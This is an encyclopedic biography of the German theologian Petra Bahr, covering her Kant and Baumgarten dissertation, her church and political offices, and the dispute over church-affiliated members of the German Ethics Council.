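# Petra Bahr's career in theology, church, politics and the German Ethics Council

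## Studies, doctorate and research in Heidelberg, to 2006

Petra Bahr, born in Lüdenscheid on 29 April 1966, is a German Protestant theologian. After research and teaching in Heidelberg and Frankfurt, she became the first culture commissioner of the Evangelische Kirche in Deutschland (EKD). She headed the Politics and Consulting division of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation from 2014 to 2016 and became regional bishop in Hanover in 2017. She sat on the German Ethics Council from 2020 to 2025. Since 2025 she has been State Secretary, the highest official below the minister, in the Federal Ministry for Education, Family Affairs, Senior Citizens, Women and Youth, according to the ministry's *Curriculum vitae* for her.

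The EKD is the federation of Germany's Protestant regional churches, each of which governs itself and has its own territory. The Evangelical Lutheran Church of Hanover is one of them. A Sprengel is a district of a regional church, headed by a regional bishop. In Germany, a political foundation does civic education and policy research, largely on public money, and is close to one party but legally separate from it. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation is close to the Christian Democratic Union (CDU), Bahr's own party. The German Ethics Council, created by law in 2007, is an independent body that advises parliament, government and the public on ethical questions. Bahr (2022) wrote in *Der Deutsche Ethikrat* that it had 26 members, including theologians, scientists, lawyers, physicians and philosophers.

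### From journalism to theology

Bahr left school in 1985 and trained as a journalist at Dortmund University's institute for journalism until 1989, according to the ministry's dates. She then studied theology and philosophy in Münster, Bochum and Jerusalem from 1989 to 1996 and passed the first theological examination, which closes the university course for future pastors. She took the second examination, which follows a practical curacy, only in 2009, the year of her ordination, so up to 2006 she worked as an academic theologian rather than as a pastor.

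The Evangelisches Studienwerk Villigst, a Protestant foundation that gives scholarships to gifted students, supported her during her studies and again from 1996 to 1999, while she worked on her doctorate. She also kept up her journalism. The German Ethics Council's profile of her lists a weekly column in *Christ & Welt*, part of the newspaper *Die Zeit*, alongside her academic publications.

### The dissertation

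Bahr took her doctorate at the University of Basel in 2002. Mohr Siebeck published her thesis in 2004 under a title that means roughly "presenting the unpresentable". The thesis covers both Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgement* and Alexander Gottlieb Baumgarten (1714–1762), the philosopher who gave aesthetics its name. A short biography by INTERFILM, a church organisation for film, mentions only the work on Kant.

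In *Darstellung des Undarstellbaren*, Bahr asks how something absolutely unpresentable, most obviously God, can be presented to the senses. A believer has only finite material to work with, such as words, pictures, gestures and music. If that material really shows God, then God looks like one more finite thing, but if it shows nothing of God, it is hard to explain what a prayer or an altarpiece is about. Bahr approaches the problem through historical semantics, tracing how the use of the word *Darstellung* changed in writings from 1750 to 1800. She finds that writers on art and writers on religion were both working on the question of how the unpresentable can be presented.

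*Darstellung* is awkward to translate. Mohr Siebeck translates it as "representation", but "presentation" distinguishes it from *Vorstellung*, which German philosophers use for any content of the mind.

Baumgarten, who wrote in Latin, came from a rationalist school with a low opinion of the senses. It held that sensory ideas were clear but confused, because someone can recognise a colour or a face without being able to list the marks by which they recognise it. Proper knowledge required such a list. Baumgarten's *Aesthetica*, which began to appear in 1750, defines aesthetics as the science of sensory knowledge and gives that knowledge its own perfection, which is beauty. Presenting something to the senses thus became an achievement with its own standards. On this view, a good poem presents many features of a thing at once, which a definition cannot do because it works by leaving things out.

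Kant uses the term more narrowly. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), to present a concept is to pair it with a corresponding intuition, something given to the senses or the imagination. For the concept of a dog, any dog will do. Basic concepts of the understanding, such as cause, need a schema, a rule that ties them to a pattern in time. No intuition is adequate to ideas of reason, such as God, so they can only be presented indirectly, through a symbol that works by analogy. Kant's example is a hand mill as the symbol of a despotic state. The two look nothing alike, but we think of both as working the same way, with one will driving everything else mechanically.

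In the same passage, Kant himself concludes that all our knowledge of God is symbolic. He argues that anyone who takes it for direct description, and credits God with a human kind of intellect and will, falls into anthropomorphism, while anyone who throws out everything sensory is left with a deism that provides no knowledge of God, even for practical purposes. He also changes the meaning of "symbol". Earlier logicians had called knowledge symbolic when it relied on mere signs, like the letters in algebra, and had contrasted it with intuition. Kant treats a symbol as a kind of intuition. In his account, the productive imagination, which makes images instead of just recalling them, supplies material that prompts more thought than any concept can hold. His examples include poets who try to give sensory form to hell, eternity and creation.

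In Bahr's account, the productive imagination and the redefined symbol link Baumgarten and Kant. She reads the *Aesthetica* and Kant's book from the perspective of the philosophy of religion, whereas readers usually take them as competing philosophies of art. She argues that Kant keeps drawing on Baumgarten's insights even where he moves beyond him. Kant's book can therefore be understood, she thinks, as an answer to unresolved problems about the sensory presentation of the unpresentable.

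The usual reading has much to support it. Kant had dismissed Baumgarten's attempt to bring judgements of beauty under rational principles as a failed hope, and he denies that beauty is perfection seen confusedly. But he also lectured for decades from Baumgarten's metaphysics textbook, and it would be strange if it had not influenced him at all. He may have broken with Baumgarten over what beauty is while following him on what the senses can do for ideas that go beyond them. The second question is the one that matters for a theory of religion. If Bahr is right about it, religious images and stories are the only form in which the idea of God can reach the senses, so doctrine cannot do without them. They are not failed descriptions of God, but they stay open to criticism because they are never adequate to the idea.

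Mohr Siebeck lists five reviews of the book, including those by Roderich Barth in the *Theologische Literaturzeitung* (2005), Friedo Ricken in the *Theologische Revue* (2006) and, outside theology, Magnus Schlette in *Das achtzehnte Jahrhundert* (2008), a journal of eighteenth-century studies. An e-book followed in 2025, with Bahr's text unrevised.

Twenty years later, Bahr still defended this view of Kant as the philosopher of limits. In an interview for zeitzeichen's *Immanuel Kant* (2024), an anniversary issue of a Protestant monthly, she said that Kant's distinctions between what we can know, what we should do and what we may hope matter because they yield several perspectives on the world that complete one another. In her view, there is no superior central perspective that merely lacks a few findings so far. She called the limits of reason an injury that never quite heals, and understood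 Kant's critique as directed against every form of overestimating oneself, which gives his enlightenment a humble side. When the interviewer remarked that Kant's call to use one's own understanding sounded stressful, Bahr agreed that he is always demanding and cited the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny, whose return to Russia many people thought irrational. She saw his return as a duty he had imposed on himself.

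Bahr's doctorate is a Dr. theol. *Bahr, Petra 1966-*, an entry in the theological bibliographic database IxTheo, gives the degree in that form, and the German Ethics Council places the doctorate in Basel's Faculty of Theology. A "Dr. phil." would not fit that faculty, although her thesis was on Baumgarten and Kant. The ministry and INTERFILM write only "Dr".

### Heidelberg and Frankfurt

Bahr finished her thesis while working at the Forschungsstätte der Evangelischen Studiengemeinschaft (FEST), a Protestant interdisciplinary research institute in Heidelberg. Accounts differ on when she started there, when she left and what post she held.

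| Source | Years at FEST | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Ministry | 1999–2006 | Head of the research field "Law, ethics, politics" |
| German Ethics Council | 2000–2005 | Consultant for theology |
| INTERFILM | 2000–2005 | Consultant for theology |
| IxTheo | 1998–2005 | First consultant, then head of "Politics, law and religion" |

The job titles are easier to reconcile than the years. According to IxTheo, Bahr began as a consultant and later took over the research field. If that is right, the ministry has used the later title for the whole period and the Ethics Council has used the earlier one. The field's name still differs, with "ethics" in one version and "religion" in the other, but both seem to refer to the same job.

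The sources disagree on when Bahr worked at FEST in Heidelberg. A start in 1998 would overlap with her Villigst doctoral scholarship, which the ministry says ran until 1999. INTERFILM also mentions a period at a management consultancy before FEST, which the ministry leaves out and which fits most easily between the end of the scholarship and a start in 2000. The disagreement over when she left probably comes from the date of her next job. The ministry says she became culture commissioner in 2007 and the Ethics Council says 2006, and each has her leaving Heidelberg the year before.

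The number of sources that agree does not help much here. The Ethics Council and INTERFILM accounts are so similar that they may well come from one biography, and the IxTheo cataloguers cite a page of the Hanover church and Wikipedia. None of the four sources is a personnel record. The safe dates are 2000 to 2005, which all four cover.

Alongside her work at FEST, Bahr taught Protestant theology at Frankfurt's Goethe University from 2000 to 2006. The German Ethics Council lists her subjects as systematic theology, philosophy of religion and ethics. Systematic theology sets out Christian teaching as a connected whole and tests it against philosophy and present-day knowledge. The ministry does not mention the post.

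Some of her publications from these years continue the work of her dissertation, and others deal with law. The first group includes her 2004 chapter on Protestant theology for a handbook of *Kulturwissenschaften*, the disciplines that study culture through its symbols, rituals and media. IxTheo's subject index for her writings also lists Susanne Langer, a philosopher of symbols, and Victor Turner, an anthropologist who worked on ritual.

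### Human dignity in a secular constitution

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. This is awkward for a state that may not take sides in religion. Christians have long explained dignity by the creation of human beings in God's image, and philosophers often explain it through Kant. If the concept needs such a justification, the constitution rests on convictions that the state cannot require of anyone. But if it doesn't, it is unclear how judges should apply it in hard cases.

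A conference in Heidelberg in February 2005 addressed the problem and led to *Menschenwürde in der säkularen Verfassungsordnung* ("human dignity in the secular constitutional order"; Bahr and Heinig, 2006). Bahr edited the book with Hans Michael Heinig, a legal scholar who, according to the University of Göttingen's list of his writings, had just edited a casebook on the law of church and state. Their book examines how useful the concept of human dignity is in disputes over torture, the protection of life, social security, the media and the law on foreigners, rather than starting from a definition.

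This is a sensible way to test the concept, because dignity has a different function in each area of law. It must rule out torture whatever the competing good, even the rescue of a hostage. In social security it must support a claim to help, and someone must then decide how much. In the law on foreigners it must apply to people who have no citizenship to appeal to. A concept that can do all this is very powerful, but it may also be so elastic that lawyers use it to justify conclusions they had already reached on other grounds.

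Bahr's documented role in the volume was as editor. Her collaboration with Heinig continued in 2007, when she contributed an essay on the meaning of public religion to a book he edited with Christian Walter. The dispute in that book was over whether German lawyers should keep using the term "state-church law", which starts from the churches as institutions, or switch to "constitutional law on religion", which starts from everyone's religious freedom.

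Bahr's own recorded answer to the question about foundations comes from the much later *zeitzeichen* interview. She said she could not imagine preserving and defending the dignity of all without a metaphysical justification. She argued that nobody can read another person's dignity off their behaviour, and that without such a justification other calculations soon push in: usefulness, levels of reason or achievement, and the logic of groups that draw strength from devaluing others. When the interviewer asked whether equal dignity for everyone was too much to ask of people, she replied that it remains a demand and asked what else it should be.

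Kant himself is the difficulty for this position, as Bahr acknowledged without prompting. She said that in places he became an ideologue of groups, because he held that only the white man could be truly enlightened and deserve full rights, and that better-travelled contemporaries criticised him for it. Bahr expects a metaphysical foundation to prevent calculations such as ranking people by their use of reason, but Kant had that foundation and still ranked them. She countered those passages with *Perpetual Peace*, the treatise in which Kant argues from the idea of one humanity. This shows that his principles can correct his prejudices but not that they will, so the case for a metaphysical grounding of dignity is weaker than she made it sound.

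## Offices in the church, a political foundation and the federal government, from 2006

Bahr left academic work to become culture commissioner, representing the EKD's governing board, the Council, in cultural affairs. Sources disagree on when she held the post. The Federal Ministry for Education, Family Affairs, Senior Citizens, Women and Youth gives 2007 to 2013, while the German Ethics Council, IxTheo and INTERFILM all give 2006 to 2014. *Sich herausfordern lassen* (2006), a notice in that year's first issue of the monthly zeitzeichen, announced that Bahr was about to become culture commissioner. The Council had therefore probably chosen her by the end of 2005, which makes 2006 the more likely start. All four sources say she started at the Konrad Adenauer Foundation in 2014, so both end dates are defensible if she changed jobs around New Year.

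### Culture commissioner of the EKD

Bahr set up the EKD's culture office in Berlin and ran it as its first commissioner. She explained the job in an interview with Gonda and Janowski (2019), in *Jede Kirche ist eine Kulturkirche* ("every church is a culture church"). The interview must predate its 2019 publication, because it introduces her as the serving commissioner. She called herself an interpreter between two worlds of language whose speakers often share more than they realise. She lobbied for the EKD's interests in cultural policy, tried to make the church's concerns known to the public, and listened to what artists and cultural institutions hoped to get from the church. Her interviewers suggested to her that many artists, film-makers, writers and theatre directors seemed to have lost all contact with the church.

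Her best-documented statement of policy is a lecture she gave on 5 March 2008 at the Protestant academy in Berlin, published in epd-Dokumentation's *Rolle der Kirchen zur »Kultur in Deutschland«* (2008). Its title calls culture a foundation, not an ornament. The lecture was part of a debate about the churches' role in "Culture in Germany", also the name of a parliamentary commission of inquiry that had reported a few months earlier. Calling culture a foundation makes cuts to its funding harder to justify. German towns and cities pay for much of the country's culture, but the law mostly treats that spending as voluntary, so councils that run short of money tend to cut it early.

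The slogan also fits her dissertation, in which she treated religious images as indispensable to doctrine. On that view, hymns and church buildings are more than decoration.

There is a well-known objection to this way of thinking in Protestant theology. In the Barmen Declaration of 1934, Protestants who opposed the Nazi-aligned wing of their church rejected any source for the church's preaching besides the one Word of God. They had watched other Protestants find revelation in the nation and its history. Anyone who calls culture a foundation has to explain why the same thing could not happen again. Bahr can reply from the Kantian side of her work that if no image is ever adequate to God, no culture can count as a revelation. This argument guards against worshipping a culture, but a church council cannot use it to decide which exhibitions to put on.

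The same issue of epd-Dokumentation reports on talks between the EKD and the Deutscher Kulturrat, an umbrella organisation of 210 national cultural associations. The Kulturrat called the church's contribution to cultural life in the countryside indispensable and wanted more of it. The EKD and the Kulturrat recommended that congregations open their buildings more often for cultural events, provided the events were compatible with the purpose of a church.

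That proviso is important because a congregation that admits only art it agrees with gives artists a place to exhibit but doesn't treat them as partners, while one that admits everything will eventually have members who object to what is hanging next to the altar. Bahr seems to have been fairly relaxed about such objections. Her interview with the Catholic monthly Herder-Korrespondenz was titled *Irritationsgewinne für den Glauben*, roughly "what faith gains from being unsettled" (Bahr, 2010).

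IxTheo's index of her publications has seven entries on Paul Gerhardt (1607–1676), more than on any other person, and they include a biography. Gerhardt was a Lutheran pastor and hymn writer, and the 400th anniversary of his birth fell in 2007, early in her term. He was a convenient subject for her because his texts are at once poetry, doctrine and part of the musical repertoire. Many Germans who never go to church know some of his verses, and concert audiences hear several of them in Bach's *St Matthew Passion*. The index also lists the 2017 anniversary of the Reformation, church music and a concert series among her subjects.

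Klaus-Martin Bresgott, a Germanist, art historian and conductor, joined Bahr's office in 2009 and has managed projects there since, according to the EKD. Johann Hinrich Claussen, previously a senior pastor in Hamburg, has been culture commissioner since February 2016, about two years after Bahr left.

### Ordination

Bahr completed her training as a pastor while she was culture commissioner. According to the ministry, she served a part-time curacy at the Chapel of Reconciliation in Berlin before her examination and ordination in 2009. The chapel stands on the former border strip in Bernauer Straße, where the East German government blew up the Church of Reconciliation in 1985.

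Ordination authorises a Protestant pastor to preach and to administer the sacraments. Bahr was not ordained during her first three years as culture commissioner, so the post did not require it. Her later career probably did, because the Hanover church accepts as regional bishops only people eligible for appointment in its service, and a theologian normally gains that eligibility through the second examination.

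### The Konrad Adenauer Foundation

From 2014 to 2016 Bahr headed Politics and Consulting, one of the main departments of the Konrad Adenauer Foundation. The department supplied policy research and advice to politicians. "Consulting" is a slightly misleading translation of *Beratung*, because the department did not sell its services to companies.

Bahr's move from a church office to a foundation close to her own party was less abrupt than it looks. She had led a research field on law and politics in Heidelberg and, as culture commissioner, had spent years presenting the church's case to politicians in Berlin. German church law lets pastors join a party but expects restraint because they serve every member of their congregation. Katrin Göring-Eckardt also combined church and politics, presiding over the EKD's synod as a Green member of the Bundestag while Bahr was culture commissioner.

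Such moves still raise a reasonable worry. The EKD wants politicians of every party to listen to it, and its representatives are less convincing as neutral partners if they may later work for one side. The foundation is legally separate from the CDU, but that only partly answers the worry, because people who deal with the foundation know which party it is close to. Bahr's connection to it has lasted, and the ministry lists her as a member of the foundation's board of trustees.

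She continued to write theology in these years, and in 2015 she published a fifty-page chapter on the ethics of culture in a handbook of Protestant ethics. The German Ethics Council lists the chapter among her writings.

### Regional bishop in Hanover

Bahr returned to church office in January 2017 as head of the Sprengel of Hanover. She preached at her induction on 22 January in the Neustädter Hof- und Stadtkirche. The manuscript, Sprengel Hannover's *Predigt vom 22.01.2017 im Gottesdienst zur Einführung in das Amt der Landessuperintendentin* (2017), begins with a group of elders in a house in Ephesus in the days of the early church. A tired woman sighs that everything used to be better, and the others nod. Their faith feels old to them, as gouty as their hands. Bahr acknowledges that there is some comfort in longing for the past.

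The biblical text for the sermon was an apt opening for a church that was losing members. It was the story in John's Gospel of an official whose son is dying. Jesus does not go with the official but tells him that his son will live, and the father has to set off home with only those words to rely on.

Bahr took office as *Landessuperintendentin*, as the title of the sermon shows. The German Ethics Council translates this as "State Superintendent", which could suggest a government post, but *Land* here means the regional church. The title changed to *Regionalbischöfin* while she was in office, most likely with the Hanover church's new constitution. IxTheo's cataloguers still entered the old title after consulting the church's website in May 2019, and the official gazette of the EKD (2020) lists a church law of 12 December 2019 that introduced the constitution. The new title is easier for outsiders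 to understand, but it should not be confused with that of the *Landesbischof*, currently Ralf Meister, who leads the whole regional church.

The best description of the job is in the April 2026 advertisement for the next regional bishop, Landeskirche Hannovers' *einen Regionalbischof / eine Regionalbischöfin (w/m/d) für den Sprengel Hannover* (2026). According to the advertisement, the Sprengel has about 400,000 Protestant church members in nine church districts. It runs from Nienburg in the north to Springe in the south and includes the city of Hanover and a good deal of countryside. The regional bishop leads it spiritually, represents the church in politics and society, supports paid staff and volunteers, and deals with conflicts. The regional bishop also sits on the bishops' council and works with the superintendents who run the districts.

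The advertisement limits the next appointment to four years, during which the new regional bishop is to critically review the structure of the Sprengel and help change it. The office that Bahr held may therefore not survive in its present form. The church's personnel committee alone chooses the bishop, in private. It may also have chosen Bahr, but she was appointed under the previous constitution, when the procedure could have been different.

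Bahr took a broad view of her duty to represent the church. The ministry's list of her voluntary work includes a seat on the broadcasting council of the public broadcaster NDR from 2019 to 2023 and one on the board of trustees of Villa Seligmann, a centre for Jewish music in Hanover. She was also a trustee of the Berlin documentation centre on displacement and expulsion until 2019, and a board member of Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank on technology and society, until 2022.

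### Religion in a secular state

In most of these roles Bahr represented a religious body to people who did not belong to it, and she wrote about that situation throughout. Her 2007 essay contributed to the lawyers' dispute over "state-church law", and its title can refer to both the meaning and the purpose of public religion. In 2017 she published *Mein Abendland*, whose subtitle describes it as a journey to the cultural and religious origins of society. *Wie viel Religion verträgt unsere Gesellschaft?* (How much religion can our society bear?) followed in 2018.

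Germany's Basic Law rules out a state church but gives religion a public role. It lets religious communities become corporations under public law and levy taxes on their members, and it makes religious instruction a regular subject in most state schools. The usual defence of this arrangement draws on Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional lawyer who argued in the 1960s that a free, secular state depends on conditions it cannot guarantee. Such a state needs citizens who care about freedom and about one another, but it cannot force them to care without ceasing to be free. It therefore relies on convictions that people acquire elsewhere, including in religious communities.

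Bahr later made a related but stronger argument when she said that she could not imagine defending equal dignity without a metaphysical justification. Böckenförde's argument required only that the convictions come from somewhere, not that any of them have a particular kind of ground.

A secular critic can answer that many people without any metaphysics defend human dignity at some personal sacrifice, and that the churches came late to human rights. German Protestants were suspicious of human rights well into the twentieth century. Bahr is evidently aware of the problem. One of her more recent articles listed in IxTheo covers the Reformation's influence on human dignity and human rights and also their *Aneignung*, or appropriation, which implies that Protestants had to make these ideas their own.

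This history weakens any claim that the idea of dignity belongs to the churches. It is weaker evidence against the claim that dignity needs a foundation, because an institution can be slow to see what follows from its own beliefs. But the critic's other point still holds. If people with no metaphysical beliefs reliably respect the dignity of others, the state can get what it needs from them too, and public religion becomes one useful source of conviction among several.

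The later books also belong to a harsher debate. *Abendland* (literally "evening land") is an old word for the Christian West, and the anti-Islam movement Pegida, which began marching in Dresden in 2014, put it in its name. The *Mein* ("my") in Bahr's title signals a personal account of the same inheritance, which leaves room for other people's. IxTheo also lists the burqa, prohibition and *Leitkultur* (a "dominant culture" that immigrants should adopt) among the subjects of her writings. These topics show why her question changed between 2007 and 2018. Public religion is easy to welcome when it is familiar. A state that gives churches a public role because religion is good for society has to explain why mosques should not have one too. If it restricts one religion for the sake of public peace, it needs a rule that would also restrict the others.

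### State Secretary

In 2025 Karin Prien, a CDU politician and the new federal minister for education and family affairs, brought Bahr into her ministry. The Berlin newspaper taz commented that Bahr had always involved herself in day-to-day politics and could now practise it in earnest.

She seems to have started between 6 and 8 May 2025, though the exact day is uncertain. The ministry took its present form on 6 May, when the chancellor redistributed responsibilities within the government. *Bahr, Petra*, her entry in the Niedersächsische Bibliographie, the state bibliography of Lower Saxony, already named her as State Secretary when last revised on 8 May. It also cites a newspaper article by Simon Benne about her move from the pulpit to the ministry. She gave up her seat on the German Ethics Council in June (German Ethics Council, 2025).

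German ministries have two kinds of state secretary. Parliamentary State Secretaries are members of the Bundestag who support the minister politically. Other State Secretaries, such as Bahr, are civil servants who each run part of the ministry and supervise its departments on the minister's behalf. The government can retire these civil servants at any time without giving reasons, because it has to be able to trust its most senior officials.

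BMBFSFJ (2026), the ministry's organisation chart of 22 January 2026, shows Bahr in office beside a second State Secretary, Ingo Behnel, but does not make clear which departments report to her. The ministry deals with families, young and older people, equality between women and men, and the promotion of democracy. According to an internal order, BMBFSFJ (2025), it also took over school education, vocational training and lifelong learning in May 2025, together with the related research and funding. It reorganised its departments accordingly from 1 November. The federal states run Germany's schools, so much of the federal work is coordination and funding, for example for all-day care in primary schools and for schools with many disadvantaged pupils. One unit on the chart, for Jewish life and dialogue between civil society and religious groups, is close to Bahr's earlier work.

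When Prien, the minister, announced her decision to review *Demokratie leben*, a programme that funds projects against extremism, members of parliament from the Social Democrats, the CDU's coalition partner, criticised her for what they called a frontal attack on civil society, taz reported.

The chart is the most recent dated source confirming that Bahr holds the post. By April 2026 the Hanover church was advertising her former post, with applications due by 25 May.

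## Appointment to the German Ethics Council and the dispute over its church members

Bahr was a regional bishop for almost all of her time on the German Ethics Council. A parliamentary group nominated her, because the churches have no right to nominate members. Critics of the Council still regarded members like her as representatives of the churches.

### How the Council gets its members

The Ethics Council Act, in the English version from the German Ethics Council (2007), provides for 26 members. The Bundestag proposes half of them and the federal government the other half, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them all. A term lasts four years, and members can serve a second one. They may not belong to the federal government, a state government or any federal or state parliament. If a member resigns early, the body that proposed that member also proposes the successor, who starts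 a full four-year term.

The parliamentary groups divide the Bundestag's half of the Council's seats among themselves. In 2020 the CDU/CSU, the joint group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, filled five seats, the Social Democrats three, and the Greens, the Left and the liberal FDP one each. The Bundestag rejected both candidates of the far-right AfD, so the Council began with 24 members. In 2024 the Bundestag rejected the AfD's one nominee, leaving the Council with 25.

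This method doesn't guarantee a sensible mix. Sigrid Graumann, a biologist and philosopher, left the Council in 2024 after eight years. She told Tomlik (2024), in *Bei Science-Fiction-Debatten habe ich mich geweigert*, that its composition is always a little accidental and that the people who choose the members often fail to agree on what expertise the Council needs. She herself complained about the number of lawyers.

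### Bahr's two terms

Bahr was one of the CDU/CSU's five nominees. The Bundestag confirmed her on 23 April 2020, and its president, Wolfgang Schäuble, appointed her as of 30 April, according to the German Ethics Council's *President of German parliament Wolfgang Schäuble appoints members* (2020). The new Council first met on 28 May.

Bahr was most likely not a member of the German Ethics Council for a little over five months in 2024. Her four-year term began on 30 April 2020 and was due to end in late April 2024, but Schäuble's successor, Bärbel Bas, reappointed her only with effect from 10 October. Nothing in the Act keeps members in office until a new appointment. When the German Ethics Council (2024) announced the October appointments, it named four members whose terms were still running, and Bahr was not one of them. A similar gap had occurred in 2020, when several members' terms ended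 on 10 April, almost three weeks before the next appointments took effect. The 2024 gap had nothing to do with Bahr personally, because other returning members had the same one. Short biographies, including Familienportal's *Dr Petra Bahr*, give 2020 to 2025 as a single period.

Her second term lasted less than eight months. The German Ethics Council dated her resignation to June 2025, but its annual report (Deutscher Ethikrat, *Jahresbericht 2025*, 2026) lists her as a member until 31 May. Both dates can be right if 31 May was her last day. She probably resigned because of her move to the ministry in early May, but neither document gives a reason.

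The Act probably did not require her to leave. It bars members of the Federal Government, which under Germany's Basic Law consists of the chancellor and the ministers, and it does not mention State Secretaries. Staying would have been awkward, though, because she would have been advising a government she worked for. Bahr gave up her seat, although the Council's rules of procedure allow members to suspend their membership, which keeps them on the mailing list without a vote.

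Bahr's seat on the Ethics Council stayed empty for six months, until Bernhard Felmberg, also a Protestant theologian and a CDU/CSU nominee, filled it on 1 December 2025. Felmberg has been the Protestant bishop for the German armed forces since 2020. From 2009 to 2013 he represented the EKD's Council to the federal government and the European Union, while Bahr was the EKD Council's culture commissioner.

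### Her functions

Bahr was an ordinary member throughout. In 2020 the Council elected the medical ethicist Alena Buyx as chair, with the lawyer Volker Lipp, the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the neuroscientist Susanne Schreiber as vice-chairs (German Ethics Council, 2020). The board that took over in November 2024, under the lawyer Helmut Frister, did not include Bahr either.

Petra Bahr's profile on the German Ethics Council's website lists her focus areas as social cohesion and participation, medical ethics at the beginning and end of life, and legal ethics. It gives her title as "Dr. phil.", although the Council correctly used "Dr. theol." in 2020.

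Working groups do most of the detailed work. They draft texts for the full Council to discuss and adopt, or prepare its conferences. The table lists Bahr's groups as they appear in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2021* (2022) and *Jahresbericht 2023* (2024), and in the report for 2025.

| Working group | Bahr's role | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Humans and machines | Member | 2021, 2023 |
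| Normative questions of dealing with a pandemic | Member | 2021 |
| Suicide | Member | 2021 |
| Concepts of normality in the life sciences | Spokesperson | 2023 |
| Annual conference 2023, on the links between human, animal and environmental health | Member | 2023 |
| Autumn conference 2023, on the "metaverse" | Spokesperson | 2023 |
| Annual conference 2024, on loneliness | Member | 2023 |
| Annual conference 2025, on solidarity | Member | 2025 |

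Membership of the pandemic group is weak evidence of influence, because 19 of the Council's 24 members belonged to it. The normality group had five members and Bahr led it, so its work is the best guide to what she wanted the Council to discuss.

The Council set up the group in March 2023 and heard three outside experts that autumn, on psychiatry, phenomenology and media studies. The group's work led to the German Ethics Council's *Normality as a Process* (2024), a discussion paper rather than a full Opinion. It appeared on 16 October, six days into Bahr's second term, though the group had finished at the end of her first. The paper discusses how descriptions turn into demands. Someone who says "That's not normal" usually means that something should be different. But people admire other departures from the norm, such as exceptional achievements in sport. The paper therefore treats normality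 as changing and dependent on context.

In a press release (German Ethics Council, 2024), Bahr asked who decides what counts as normal. In the Council's newsletter, *Infobrief 02/24* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2024), she said that ethics must watch for ideas of normality that conflict with human dignity, self-determination and justice.

### The objection of 2020

The Giordano Bruno Foundation, a secular humanist organisation, attacked the new Council as unrepresentative within weeks of the appointments. In *Das Versagen des Deutschen Ethikrates* ("the failure of the German Ethics Council"), the foundation's spokesman, the philosopher Michael Schmidt-Salomon, counted nine members out of 24 who held positions in the Christian churches or their welfare organisations, and two more who represented Islam and Judaism. He found only one member, Nida-Rümelin, who had visibly stood up for people without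 a religion, who made up 38 percent of the population. He added that most church members disagree with their churches' official line on ethical questions, so the Council did not reflect their views either.

The foundation's statement does not list the nine. Five of the 24 members had doctorates in Christian theology: Bahr, Franz-Josef Bormann, Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt, Andreas Lob-Hüdepohl and Kerstin Schlögl-Flierl. If the nine include all five, the other four came from other fields. Graumann could well be one of them, because she was rector of a Protestant university in Bochum. She said she had joined the Council to raise questions of justice and discrimination, so a church post can reveal little about what someone argues.

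Schmidt-Salomon also criticised the Council's position on assisted suicide. In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court had struck down a criminal ban on regular, organised assistance with suicide. He had spoken against the ban in court as an expert, and he thought it a scandal that most of the Council's members had backed it. Nine members had dissented in 2017 in favour of more self-determination at the end of life, but six of them were no longer on the Council. He said religious conservatives were over-represented among the newcomers, and he feared that they would have voted with the majority.

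This argument is weaker than it looks. The Bundestag had passed the ban in 2015, so an advisory body could also have favoured it without the influence of a religious bloc. The departures don't prove much either. About half the Council changed in 2020, partly because members may serve no more than two terms, so one would expect four or five of the nine dissenters to leave anyway.

The women's rights organisation TERRE DES FEMMES (2020) followed with an open letter to the Council on 18 June. It took its figures from the foundation, so the letter does not independently support the count. It also described about half the members as representing conservative religious values, which the count does not show, since Schmidt-Salomon had counted church functions and religious backgrounds. The organisation was worried about women's self-determination, above all on abortion, and about its campaign for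 compulsory ethics lessons in schools. It asked for members whose profession does not already mark them as close to conservative religion.

The letter criticised a woman on the Council as a representative of conservative Islam. This can only have meant Muna Tatari, an Islamic theologian. She described her approach very differently in Deutscher Ethikrat's *Der Deutsche Ethikrat stellt sich vor*, a collection of short statements by the members appointed in 2020. She wanted theology to support peace and emancipation, in terms that also work in secular settings. Her description does not prove the label wrong, but the letter offered no evidence for it.

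Neither organisation named Bahr, but as a serving regional bishop she was as clear an example of what they objected to as anyone on the Council.

### The case for theologians

The Act requires the Council to cover theological concerns, as well as scientific, medical, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal ones. A Council chosen to exclude theologians would therefore break the law. But the Act doesn't say how many theologians there should be and doesn't mention churches, so it does not justify having nine church functionaries or any other number.

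It asks for a variety of ethical approaches and a "pluralist spectrum of opinion", but does not require the Council to mirror the population. A Council with one outspoken advocate for the non-religious meets that standard only weakly, so the foundation had a point on this. Schmidt-Salomon weakened the argument by also complaining that most members fell below the level of academic ethics, since choosing the best-qualified members would probably not produce the most representative Council.

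Bahr's statement in the 2020 collection in effect answers the criticism, although none of the statements mention it. She described the Council as a place for reflecting publicly, on behalf of others, on questions that have no quick, clear answer. In her view, it brought together people with different disciplines, worldviews and life histories to turn opinions into well-founded judgements. She thought society could develop a feeling for ethical debate only if people put up with different perspectives and believed that a good argument might convince them. She saw a place for theological ethics on the Council because basic Christian convictions had shaped society's understanding of its own norms and would continue to challenge it.

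The historical half of that last argument is true but gives her little support. Christianity's influence on German ideas about dignity or duty is a reason to have someone on the Council who knows the tradition, but that person could be a historian. The other half is stronger, because a theologian who believes in the tradition can use it to question assumptions that all the other members share. Still, one or two theologians might be enough for this, and Bahr did not discuss numbers. If different worldviews make the Council's judgements good, her argument also supports appointing more members who speak for the non-religious.

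Lob-Hüdepohl, a Catholic theologian, set a stricter standard in the same collection. He wrote that people in a plural society have to justify what is good with arguments that can convince everyone. Under this standard, a theologian can draw ideas from faith but cannot appeal to its authority.

Bahr also had doubts about ethics councils, though they differed from the foundation's. In slides from October 2022, she asked whether society should delegate ethical questions to such bodies at all and whether there was a danger of rule by experts. Her description of the Council as reflecting on behalf of others raises the same difficulty, because the Council's reflection can easily replace theirs.

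### Office-holder or individual

Much of the dispute is about whether a bishop on the Council represents her church or argues as an individual. The foundation's count is a serious objection if such members represent their churches, because nine of the 24 could then act as a bloc. If they argue as individuals, their church posts matter about as much as a law professor's university.

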